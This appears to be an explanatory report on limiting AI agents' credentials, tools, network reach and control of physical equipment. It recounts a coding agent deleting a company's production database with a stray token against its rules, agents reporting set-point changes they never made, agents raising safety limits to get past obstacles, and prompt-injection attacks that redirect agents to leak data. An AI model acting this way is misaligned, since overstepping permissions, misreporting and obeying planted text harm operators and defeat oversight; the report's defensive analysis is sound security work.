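The six agencies strongly recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would keep agents away from the controls of a power station or the inventory of a pathogen laboratory.

Yet the agencies acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work. They also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, including requiring several agents to agree and a person to approve. These controls would have little purpose if agents never took such actions. The advice makes most sense as a default for now. The agencies tell organisations to start with low-risk tasks, expand gradually, and expect unexpected behaviour until security practices and standards mature, but they do not say how to judge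 when that has happened.

A bigger problem is that the advice classifies tasks by risk, but the damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. An agent doing a harmless task is still dangerous if it has a powerful credential, as a small software company discovered in April 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of what happened there. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

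The agent needed a token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's tokens gave full access to the account, including the ability to delete live data, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. The agent deleted the production database with a single request that took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

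Most of the ordinary remedies would have helped only under certain conditions.

- A separate identity for the agent would not have stopped the deletion, because the agent used a token that belonged to something else.
- A short-lived token would have helped only if it had already expired.
- Proof-of-possession would have helped only if the matching private key had been out of the agent's reach.
- A token limited to domain changes would have stopped the deletion, but Railway didn't offer one. Crane writes that its users had been requesting such tokens for years.
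- Storing the token where the agent couldn't read it would also have stopped the deletion, and PocketOS could have done that itself.

Cursor's instructions and the project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. Crane quotes a long "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke and says it guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model writes such an explanation afterward, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The deletion itself is better evidence for Crane's conclusion that instructions to a model are advisory, and that the token system and the provider's interface should enforce the limits.

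Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, while angry at both suppliers and already in touch with lawyers. Much less of it is about PocketOS's own storage of the token and reliance on a single set of backups than about the suppliers. The outcome was also better than Crane feared at the time, as Railway later helped recover the data and patched its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database, which dates the deletion to 24 April.

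### How common such cases are

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents exceed their permissions. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that sells training and certificates in cloud security. In the survey, 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident that led to exposed data, disruption or financial loss. That figure would include an agent that leaked a file it was allowed to read, but might miss one that opened a forbidden file without causing damage. It also counts a company with a thousand agents and one incident the same as a company with frequent incidents.

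Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* repeats survey figures from Kiteworks: 63% of organisations cannot enforce limits on the purposes for which agents act, and 60% cannot quickly stop an agent that misbehaves. Kiteworks sells data-security software and Zuplo sells software that controls access to programming interfaces, so both companies gain if readers are alarmed, though Zuplo warns that the figures come from a vendor. The survey covers missing controls and doesn't measure what agents did. At most, the two surveys suggest that many companies have had some trouble with agents and many lack the means to contain it.

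### NIST's work on agent identity

Many of the standards needed to identify AI agents already exist, and NIST is trying to work out how to combine them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme for this in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the programme into three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST wants more organisations to use agents and considers security necessary for their confidence. The initiative imposes no duties, but Pillsbury, a law firm, advises clients to take part because NIST's frameworks often shape what supervisors and government buyers later expect.

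The concept paper by Booth and colleagues came from another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents working examples from commercial products. They ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how to tie an agent's action to the person who authorised it. They also ask what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources, since a user might be entitled to see each piece but not the combined result.

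The paper's scope is narrower than its title. It covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Its proposed examples are office work, security analysis and software development, with no mention of machinery. A cloud laboratory that takes orders from its customers' agents would have to deal with both untrusted outside agents and machinery.

According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST drew on them for its August warning about borrowed accounts. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development. The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously.

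NIST then published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Organisations should keep the rules on what an agent may do separate from the agent's decisions about what to try, and record the agent's actions in a log it cannot alter. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy requires several of these measures together.

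NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully satisfy every principle. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide with tested designs. David Soto, security chief at the security vendor Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts are "barely starting". That is a fair description of the implementation, though it is harsh on the principles. A laboratory or utility that deploys agents before the guide appears has to combine existing standards and products itself and find any stray access tokens.

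## Limits on external tools and network reach

Permissions determine what an identity may do, while limits on tools and network reach determine which interfaces an agent has at all. An agent that finds a stray token can't use it without a way to send it somewhere. The agent at PocketOS found a credential that could delete the company's data, but it also needed a way to send a request to Railway. Operators benefit from using both kinds of restriction, because an overly broad permission does less harm if no tool can exercise it, and a tool left connected by mistake does less harm if the agent's credential doesn't cover it.

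Limiting an agent's tools does little if one of the remaining tools is general-purpose. An agent with a command line or an unrestricted browser can regain most of the capabilities its operator removed, because it can write its own requests to the same servers. The operator has to remove these tools too, or confine them to a sandbox with no access to anything valuable.

### What each limit stops

The simplest limit is an allowlist, which names the only tools an agent may call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend listing approved versions as well as tools, and checking them regularly. They warn that attackers may publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones, and that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. An allowlist blocks such tools, but it allows every use of a listed tool, including harmful ones. A deny list, which names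 only what is forbidden, is weaker because it allows anything its author didn't think of.

Replacing a tool with a read-only version prevents the agent from using it to change data. The biologist's agent could then search the sample database but not relabel a sample. It could still use another tool to disclose what it read. A web browser is hard to make read-only because the address of a page can carry data to whoever runs the site.

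An operator can also restrict the values an agent can pass in a call, as when the incubator driver rejects temperatures above 40 degrees. These limits work well on numbers and short lists of options, such as six chambers or a dozen approved email recipients, but badly on free text, because no simple rule separates a harmless paragraph, program or DNA sequence from a harmful one. They also apply to one call at a time, so a limit of $200 per payment permits fifty payments of $199.

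Caps on rate and spending limit how much an agent can lose. If a purchasing agent can make five payments a day of at most $200 each, it can't lose more than $1,000 in a day. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) is about attacks that waste an agent's resources, including "denial-of-wallet" attacks that run up the victim's bill. Caps reduce the damage from these attacks too. They offer little protection when a single action does the damage, as when PocketOS lost its database to one request.

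The strictest network limit is no outside connection. The agent then can't send data out, fetch code or contact outsiders, but it also can't use a model that runs on the developer's servers, so the operator needs one that runs on site. A looser option is to allow traffic only to listed destinations. A filter that checks addresses doesn't show what happens to data after it reaches a permitted destination. If the agent may use a file-sharing site, it can pass files to anyone with an account there. A permitted server with its own internet connection can give the agent a route to the rest of the internet, as one did in the Hugging Face intrusion.

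A gateway is a policy enforcement point through which the agent must send every tool call. It applies the operator's rules to the tool's name and arguments, and keeps a record. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such defences to the reference monitor, a security concept from the 1970s. A reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Operators can add some gateways without altering the agent. But a gateway lets through any call that satisfies its rules, and it cannot observe what the tool does after receiving the call.

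### Outside text as a way in

Tools also bring in outside text, which creates a risk of prompt injection. A supplier's web page might contain a line, invisible to human readers, that tells AI agents to email the laboratory's price list to a certain address. When the biologist's agent opens the page to check a catalogue number, the model may treat the line as another request from the biologist. The agent could then send the email without anyone stealing a credential, because it already has the permission and the tool to do so.

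A read-only browser would not have prevented this. Outsiders can influence an agent through any tool that returns text they can write, whether that text comes from a web page, an email, a shared document or a sample label.

Databases had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them, until programmers began sending the command and the user's input separately. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this fix works because software can use a database language's grammar to tell commands from data. English has no grammar that separates the two, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

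In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how often such attacks work against an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich, where the agent encounters a planted instruction while doing an ordinary task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on others, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks raised the average success rate across five harmful goals from 57% on one try to 80% over 25 tries.

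The model is now old, so these figures don't describe current agents. The jump from 11% to 81% is still a warning to anyone reading a supplier's test results, because an agent that resists a fixed set of attacks may do far worse against an attacker who has studied it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a later public competition, which Gray Swan ran with sponsorship from AISI and several AI developers. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were easier to hijack (4.8%) than agents that operated a computer screen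 (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that every model was hijacked at least once.

These rates don't translate directly into the risk for a working agent. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, an advantage that most real attackers lack. But the rates also count every failed draft, and a real attacker can discard those and use the one that works. Contestants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, even though its rate was only 0.5%. A buyer also can't assume that a more capable model is safer, because the contest showed no statistically significant link between resistance and scores on a difficult science test.

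*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gray Swan has since held further rounds, up to August 2026. It also gives CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower measured figure suggests that some tasks are much harder to attack than others, so an operator may reduce the risk considerably by choosing carefully which tasks to give an agent.

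One defence is to scan incoming text for hidden instructions. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the filter PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini for software-project tasks. Newly generated attacks still succeeded 11.7% of the time, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 65% to 30%. Narisetty and colleagues also cite Nasr and colleagues, who tested twelve published defences that relied on the model or on filters. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

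### Keeping outside text out of the plan

Another approach is to assume that some hidden instructions will get through to a model, and to build the software so that they can't add an action. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this with two models. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing that the tools return. It writes a short program. If the biologist asks the agent to email her supervisor a summary of the failed cultures, the program might look like this:

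```
notes = read_culture_notes(status="failed")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email(to="supervisor", body=summary)
```

Ordinary software runs the program line by line. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a second email because the planning model finished the program before anything opened the notes.

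An attacker might still corrupt the data in a legitimate call. For example, if the program looked up the supervisor's address in the notes, a false address there would divert the email. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's remedy, which is to label every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy and allows or denies the call.

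In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates to others. They adapted AgentDojo's 97 tasks, planted attacks in them to make 949 cases, and ran each case on five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately.

All the remaining successful attacks came from hand-offs between agents. In one demonstration, a user asks the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. One agent reads the applicant database, where someone has planted an instruction. A coordinating agent pastes the resulting summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the entire request as its user's instruction, so it also emails the applicants' details to an outsider. The data leaked even though each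 agent used CaMeL correctly. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, no attack in the 949 cases succeeded on any model.

This protection made the agents complete fewer tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Separating the channels lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

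Most of the security gain came from two older models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The test therefore can't measure how much security CaMeL would add to the best current models. GPT-5.5 may still need protection, since nobody had tailored these attacks to it.

Narisetty and colleagues tailored an attack to Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against rules that a model writes for the task. They ran their tests on 24 AgentDojo tasks using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the tailored attack did no better, at 2.6%. The share of tasks that the agent completed while under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools of this kind. They describe their result as preliminary and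 acknowledge that the tailored attack may simply have been weak.

Such defences do worse when the agent can't know its steps in advance. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests ten defences on open-ended tasks, in which agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation and left the work unfinished. An updated version of *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of these tasks. Laboratory protocols and plant maintenance routines follow a more fixed sequence of steps than office errands do, so planning first may work better in the settings with the most dangerous equipment. This is a guess, because none of these tests involved an agent controlling physical equipment.

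Some tasks require an agent to act on what it reads, such as "Add any meeting requests in my inbox to my calendar". CaMeL handles such cases by asking the user to confirm, so an attacker can try to deceive the user instead. Restricting the agent's actions also doesn't stop an injection from making a summary misleading, and a technician who relies on that summary may still take the wrong action.

### Two harmless tools, one dangerous pair

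A laboratory agent might have a program that designs DNA sequences and a form for ordering DNA from a supplier. With only the program, the agent can just write sequences to a file, and with only the form, it can just order sequences that a scientist has already chosen. With both, it can design a sequence and have it delivered without anyone looking at it.

Most of the limits in this section would allow an agent to design a harmful sequence with one tool and order it with another. Both the design program and the order form belong on the allowlist. Read-only access wouldn't help, because the design program changes nothing outside its own file and the order form has to be able to submit orders. Bounds on the order can fix the supplier, the delivery address and the maximum length, but not what the sequence does. A spending cap may not help, since one inexpensive order could be enough. The network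 filter has to permit the supplier's site. A gateway that checks each call separately will pass the design job and, an hour later, the purchase, because each looks normal on its own.

A rule about data flow can catch the combination of the design program and the order form. Using CaMeL's labels, the laboratory could mark each sequence from the design program with its source and set the order form to reject any sequence with that mark. The agent could still reorder standard items from a catalogue. But many biologists would want an agent precisely so that it can design new sequences and order them, which this rule would prevent. A better rule would let the agent put designed sequences in a basket and leave the purchase to a person, with the supplier's own screening as a further check.

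The rule works only while the label stays attached to the sequence. CaMeL can preserve the label because the sequence remains inside the software that runs the program. An ordinary gateway can inspect the model's calls but not what the model does between them, so if the model rewrites the sequence in its own text, the gateway has no label to check. Narisetty and colleagues regard this as an open problem for defences that operators add to existing agents. A user can also remove the label, deliberately or not, by copying the sequence from the file into a new request, because CaMeL treats everything the user types as trusted.

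The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separating duties among agents, with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The laboratory could give the design program to one agent and the order form to another. As with the job applicants' details, this helps only if the label stays attached when one agent passes its work to the other.

Someone also has to identify the dangerous combination of tools in advance. The GitHub assistant's 40 tools form 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible sets of three, more than a security team is likely to review. Eight tools form 28 pairs and 56 sets of three, so removing 80% of the tools removes 96% of the pairs.

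The team can save more work by sorting tools into those that create or reveal something sensitive and those that send something out of the laboratory, and restricting the flow of data between the two groups. Each new tool then needs to be sorted once instead of compared with every other tool. The sorting has to be right, though, and some tools belong in both groups, such as an electronic notebook that holds unpublished results and automatically shares them with outside collaborators.

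## Limits on physical actuation

An agent with a valid token and an approved tool can still break a machine. Suppose the biologist's agent tells a centrifuge to spin at 15,000 revolutions a minute. That speed is safe for the rotor listed in the laboratory's records, but a colleague replaced it this morning with a larger one that can't safely spin that fast. The agent is allowed to use the centrifuge and the driver accepts the speed, so neither check prevents the accident. Preventing it requires a limit that depends on the state of the equipment.

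### What changes when a command moves matter

Nobody can restore a shattered centrifuge rotor or the samples inside it, so a limit on actuation has to stop a harmful command before it takes effect, not just log it for later review.

Physical processes also limit how long a controller can take to respond. An LLM often needs seconds to produce its next tool call, which is fast enough to control a room's heating but far too slow to stop a robot arm from hitting someone. Most research has been on slow systems. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) reports experiments on laboratory-scale equipment with slow dynamics, as well as practical barriers to using the method where timing or safety is critical.

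Issuing a command doesn't mean the machine has completed the operation, as *PLCWorld* (2026) points out. The paper tests programs that LLMs write for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that read sensors and drive motors. If a program tells a gripper to close and immediately starts the conveyor, the part may fall, so the program has to wait for a sensor to confirm that the gripper has closed.

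Finally, stopping can do harm, because a machine that freezes halfway through an operation may end up in a worse state than if it had continued.

### From advice to bounded set-points

One limit is to let the agent only give advice, so that a person reads its suggestion and enters the command. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an assistant for PLC programmers with four levels of access, from only writing text at the first to loading a program onto the controller at the fourth, after the engineer explicitly confirms. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter limit, under which an LLM never has the authority to execute anything.

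Restricting an agent to giving advice is a weak limit, even though the agent can't operate the equipment directly. An operator who enters whatever the agent suggests adds only delay, and if the agent's software is already connected to the controller, a change of settings can let the agent operate the equipment itself.

The next option is to let the agent choose set-points within fixed bounds. A set-point is the target that an ordinary controller works towards, such as 37 degrees. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested this on a real plant in South Korea that dries air for a test chamber. Every command went through a layer of software outside the agent. The layer checked whether the agent was allowed to change that set-point, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had recently made a change. It also limited the size of each step and the total change over time. If the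 command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back and recorded it.

In 14 live runs, the layer received 61 commands and blocked 25. Fifteen of the blocked commands had a set-point that wasn't allowed in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one exceeded the limit on a single step. The agents still brought the air to its target in 12 runs.

The refusal rate makes the agents look more reckless than they were. Joo and Kim had told them the goal but not which set-point they could use, so they could learn the limits only by having requests refused. Eleven of the refusals concerned the chilled-water set-point. The experimenters had chosen to forbid these requests, but they were reasonable, since according to the plant's notes that set-point should be adjusted together with the supply-air temperature.

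More worryingly, agents in at least four runs reported changes that they hadn't made. One agent sent no commands for over three hours but described five adjustments and gave a reading of the new value for four of them. When it found that the set-point hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant. An operator who relied on its reports would have been misinformed about the state of the equipment, so Joo and Kim recommend treating the layer's log as the record of what happened.

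Anthropic is trying to make such bounds routine for laboratory and factory instruments. Its Model Hardware Standard, which it opened to a first group of users in August 2026, includes a driver that generates a reference file for each device. The file lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Such a file would probably have prevented many of the refusals in South Korea.

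The standard also lets an agent combine commands into a script, which the devices then run without waiting for the model to reason about each step. A gateway that checks only the agent's own calls would receive a single request to run a file, so limits on the commands in the script need to be in the driver or the device. Anthropic acknowledges that its Claude models still need expert oversight with physical equipment. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Claude that some errors came from foam in the protein samples, not a software bug.

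Fixed bounds are also limited because the same value can be safe in one state and dangerous in another. In the centrifuge, a speed that is safe for the smaller rotor can be dangerous for the larger one. An operator can set the bound for the worst case, but then the agent can never run the smaller rotor at full speed.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance uses the current state of the system to decide when to intervene. A complex primary controller normally runs the system while a monitor watches that controller, and a simpler backup controller takes over when the system nears a limit. The backup may perform poorly, but engineers can verify that it is safe.

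Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour to explain when a safety monitor must intervene. The car hasn't yet broken a rule against hitting the wall, but no driver could now avoid the collision. The monitor therefore has to act earlier, while the backup can still prevent it.

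A car travelling at speed *v* with brakes that slow it at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 100 miles an hour (44.7 metres a second) and a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 143 metres. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the car covers another 22 metres, so the monitor has to intervene about 165 metres from the wall, before anything looks wrong.

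Hobbs and colleagues also describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio three times before a collision-avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller here was a human. The system required no information about why he was diving, only about where the aircraft was heading and whether it could still pull up.

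The idea appeals to people who want to use AI models in machinery because it does not depend on how the primary controller works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on Simplex, an established version in which a switch transfers control to the verified backup. In principle, an operator could replace the model every few months without repeating the safety analysis.

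*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), works out when this is true. One condition is that the agent has no other channel to the actuator. A monitor in front of a valve is no help if the agent can also log in to the valve's maintenance port.

Another problem arises when the agent can keep trying. If a check wrongly passes 5% of dangerous commands, and an agent proposes a different dangerous command after each refusal, the chance that at least one gets through after *k* tries is 1 − 0.95^*k*, assuming the check's errors are independent. That is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. If the check always makes the same mistakes, retrying doesn't add to the risk. The agent needn't be malicious, since agents normally try again after a refusal. To address this, Wan and colleagues suggest calculating the whole set of safe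 actions before the agent proposes anything, and controlling the chance that this set contains even one dangerous action. The agent can then choose from the set as often as it likes in that state without raising the chance of error.

If two states of the equipment look the same to its sensors but require different actions, no monitor can be both reliably safe and reliably useful. This is a proven limit that better software can't remove. For example, if a centrifuge can't detect which rotor it holds, a monitor has to assume the larger one to be safe.

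### Guards for robots that take instructions in English

Engineers can define a crash for an aircraft more easily than they can list every way an office robot could hurt someone, because the danger of an object such as a hammer depends on how the robot plans to use it. Several groups have therefore built guards that use an LLM to interpret the situation and ordinary software to make the decision.

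*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard. An LLM that is not given the user's request uses a map of the robot's surroundings to translate general rules, such as a ban on harming people, into precise constraints, such as a region the robot must not enter. Conventional software then checks the robot's plan against these constraints and replaces the plan if it violates them.

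Researchers tested the RoboGuard safety guard by attacking a robot's planner with prompts designed to make the robot block an emergency exit, knock a shelf onto someone or do similar harm. In simulation, RoboGuard cut the best attack's success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all of its safe tasks. The success rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see the guard's internal workings. On a real wheeled robot with 35 harmful requests, the attack always succeeded without the guard and never with it.

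RoboGuard did much worse in a different test. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own guard, SafeGate, on 230 household and assistance tasks. Of the 100 unsafe commands, RoboGuard accepted 39% and SafeGate accepted none. SafeGate accepted 92.8% of the safe commands. Much of the danger in these tests came from missing information, as when someone asks a robot to take a bottle to the person in the bedroom without saying what is in it. A rule against harming people doesn't help much in such cases unless the guard asks for the missing information.

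SafeGate's perfect score should also be treated with caution, because its developers wrote the benchmark. Even on a random sample, no failures in 100 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. A guard can also avoid accepting dangerous commands by refusing nearly everything. GPT-4o, with a simple prompt and no special software, accepted no unsafe commands either, but it put off 48% of the safe ones to ask for more information.

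Both guards ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so guards that run on newer models may interpret hazards better. But newer models may also be harder to contain. RoboGuard can check a plan because the planner writes it with a fixed list of actions, such as going to a named place. In tests by Anthropic, a general chat model with no robotics training could, on a good run, write its own tools and walk a four-legged robot through a maze. A guard that can only interpret a fixed list of actions can't check such code.

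Authorisation needs to be checked as well as physical safety. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) observes that a robot can move safely while carrying out a mission that nobody authorised, for example by delivering a sample to the wrong laboratory.

### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

An interlock is easier to trust than these guards because it does much less. A switch on a centrifuge lid, for example, cuts power to the motor when the lid is open. It doesn't interpret anything, and no command from the agent passes through it.

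Large plants use safety instrumented systems for the same purpose. Each has a sensor, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve, all separate from the equipment that normally runs the process. If pressure in a reactor passes a fixed limit, the logic unit closes the feed valve, whatever the control room or an agent commands. An agent may be able to read the system's measurements, but it should have no way to change the limit or switch the system off.

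The main international standard for such systems, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, ranks them by safety integrity level (SIL). The standard's contents list shows separate targets for systems that rarely have to act and for those that act often or continuously. The software company itemis gives the values below, where each range includes its lower end but not its upper end.

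| Level | Probability of failure on demand (rare demands) | Upper limit in words | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent demands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 demands | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 demands | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an event that requires the system to act. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial safety equipment, sets the threshold for rare demands at one a year.

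RoboGuard's failure rate of 2.3% falls within the range for SIL 1, but that alone doesn't make it a SIL 1 device. The range applies to random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. According to itemis, it is hard to assign a meaningful probability to faults in software or in a specification, so the standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop the system. A relay that sticks once in 100 demands does so regardless of who uses it, whereas a flawed software guard fails every time someone exploits the flaw. This is how the same guard could fail 2.3% of the time in one test and 39% in another.

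### Adding up the layers

Suppose an agent sends a piece of equipment 10 out-of-range commands a year, each of which would cause an accident if it took effect. An independent interlock fails once in 100 demands. The expected number of accidents is

10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year,

or one every ten years. A second interlock of the same quality, independent of the first, reduces this to

10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year,

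or one in a thousand years. Two cheap devices together give a result that would be very hard to get from one good device, which is why engineers like to use layers.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation simplifies how interlocks fail. PR electronics, another equipment maker, classes ten demands a year as high demand, so an engineer would normally use the failure rate per hour. A real interlock typically breaks without anyone noticing and stays broken until a test or an accident reveals it. If staff test it once a year, an average failure probability of 0.01 corresponds to one such break every 50 years. The interlock is then out of action for half a year on average, long enough for five bad commands, which gives five accidents every 50 years, or 0.1 a year as before. If staff repair it after the first accident, the figure is closer to 0.02. The simple calculation therefore errs on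 the pessimistic side, provided that the interlock is independent of the agent.

If the agent can alter the interlock, the figure of 0.01 no longer applies. Suppose an agent's task keeps failing because a temperature limit of 40 degrees cuts off the heater. If the agent can raise the limit to 60, it may do so to get past an obstacle, which is also why OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. All ten commands could then cause accidents. If the agent disables both interlocks on even one occasion in 100, the expected number of accidents returns to about 0.1 a year, and the second interlock adds almost no protection.

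*PLCBench* (2026) cites Triton, malware that attackers used against a plant's safety controllers, as one of the cases showing that compromised control or protection functions can affect physical operations.

The second way for the calculation to fail is a shared cause. Two interlocks may rely on the same temperature sensor or power supply, or the same technician may have calibrated both of them wrongly. Part 6 of the standard, from the IEC (2010), includes a method for estimating the effect of shared hardware faults. In a simple version, a fraction *β* of each interlock's failures also disables the other. With a failure probability of *p* for each, the chance that both fail is roughly

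*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

If *β* is 10%, this comes to about 0.0011, so the equipment has 0.011 accidents a year, eleven times as many as with independent interlocks.

| Arrangement | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|
| No interlock | 10 |
| One interlock | 0.1 |
| Two independent interlocks | 0.001 |
| Two interlocks, 10% of failures shared | 0.011 |
| Two interlocks, all failures shared | 0.1 |
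| Two interlocks, agent disables both one time in 100 | 0.1 |
| Two interlocks, agent always disables both | 10 |

Guards built on AI models are especially likely to share causes of failure with the systems they check. In the RoboGuard tests, GPT-4o both wrote the robot's plans and interpreted the safety rules, so a hazard that GPT-4o doesn't recognise could get past both. Using a different model for the guard would help, but developers train many models on similar text, and nobody knows how to estimate *β* reliably for them.

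The figure of ten commands a year may also be wrong. Joo and Kim's agents averaged 1.8 refusals per run, or about 650 a year at one run a day. Few of those commands would have been dangerous, but the rate suggests that an interlock shouldn't be the first thing to stop an agent. Software bounds in front of the interlock can reject most bad commands, so that it acts rarely, as its designers expected. The operator can also cut off an agent that keeps trying, as Joo and Kim did after five refusals in a row.

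### One-way links and missing wires

All of the limits so far leave some route by which a command can reach the equipment. A one-way data link, or data diode, removes that route. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so measurements can leave the plant but no signal can return. An agent outside can analyse every reading but cannot open a valve, however good it is at finding software flaws.

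A data diode that lets data out of a plant but not in restricts an outside agent to giving advice, and it enforces that restriction in hardware. A diode installed in the opposite direction protects secrets but doesn't block harmful commands. Ordinary network protocols also require a reply to each message, so the operator needs extra equipment at both ends of the link to imitate the replies.

Plants still need software updates and new settings, which staff often bring in on a laptop or memory stick. A diode blocks commands that an agent sends over the link, but it does not stop staff from carrying in files that the agent wrote.

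The strongest limit is to have no actuator that software can move. A pathogen freezer can have a mechanical lock and key, and a drain valve can have a handwheel instead of a motor. Neither an agent nor an outsider who takes over its computer can then operate the lock or valve directly, although either could still try to persuade someone to operate it.

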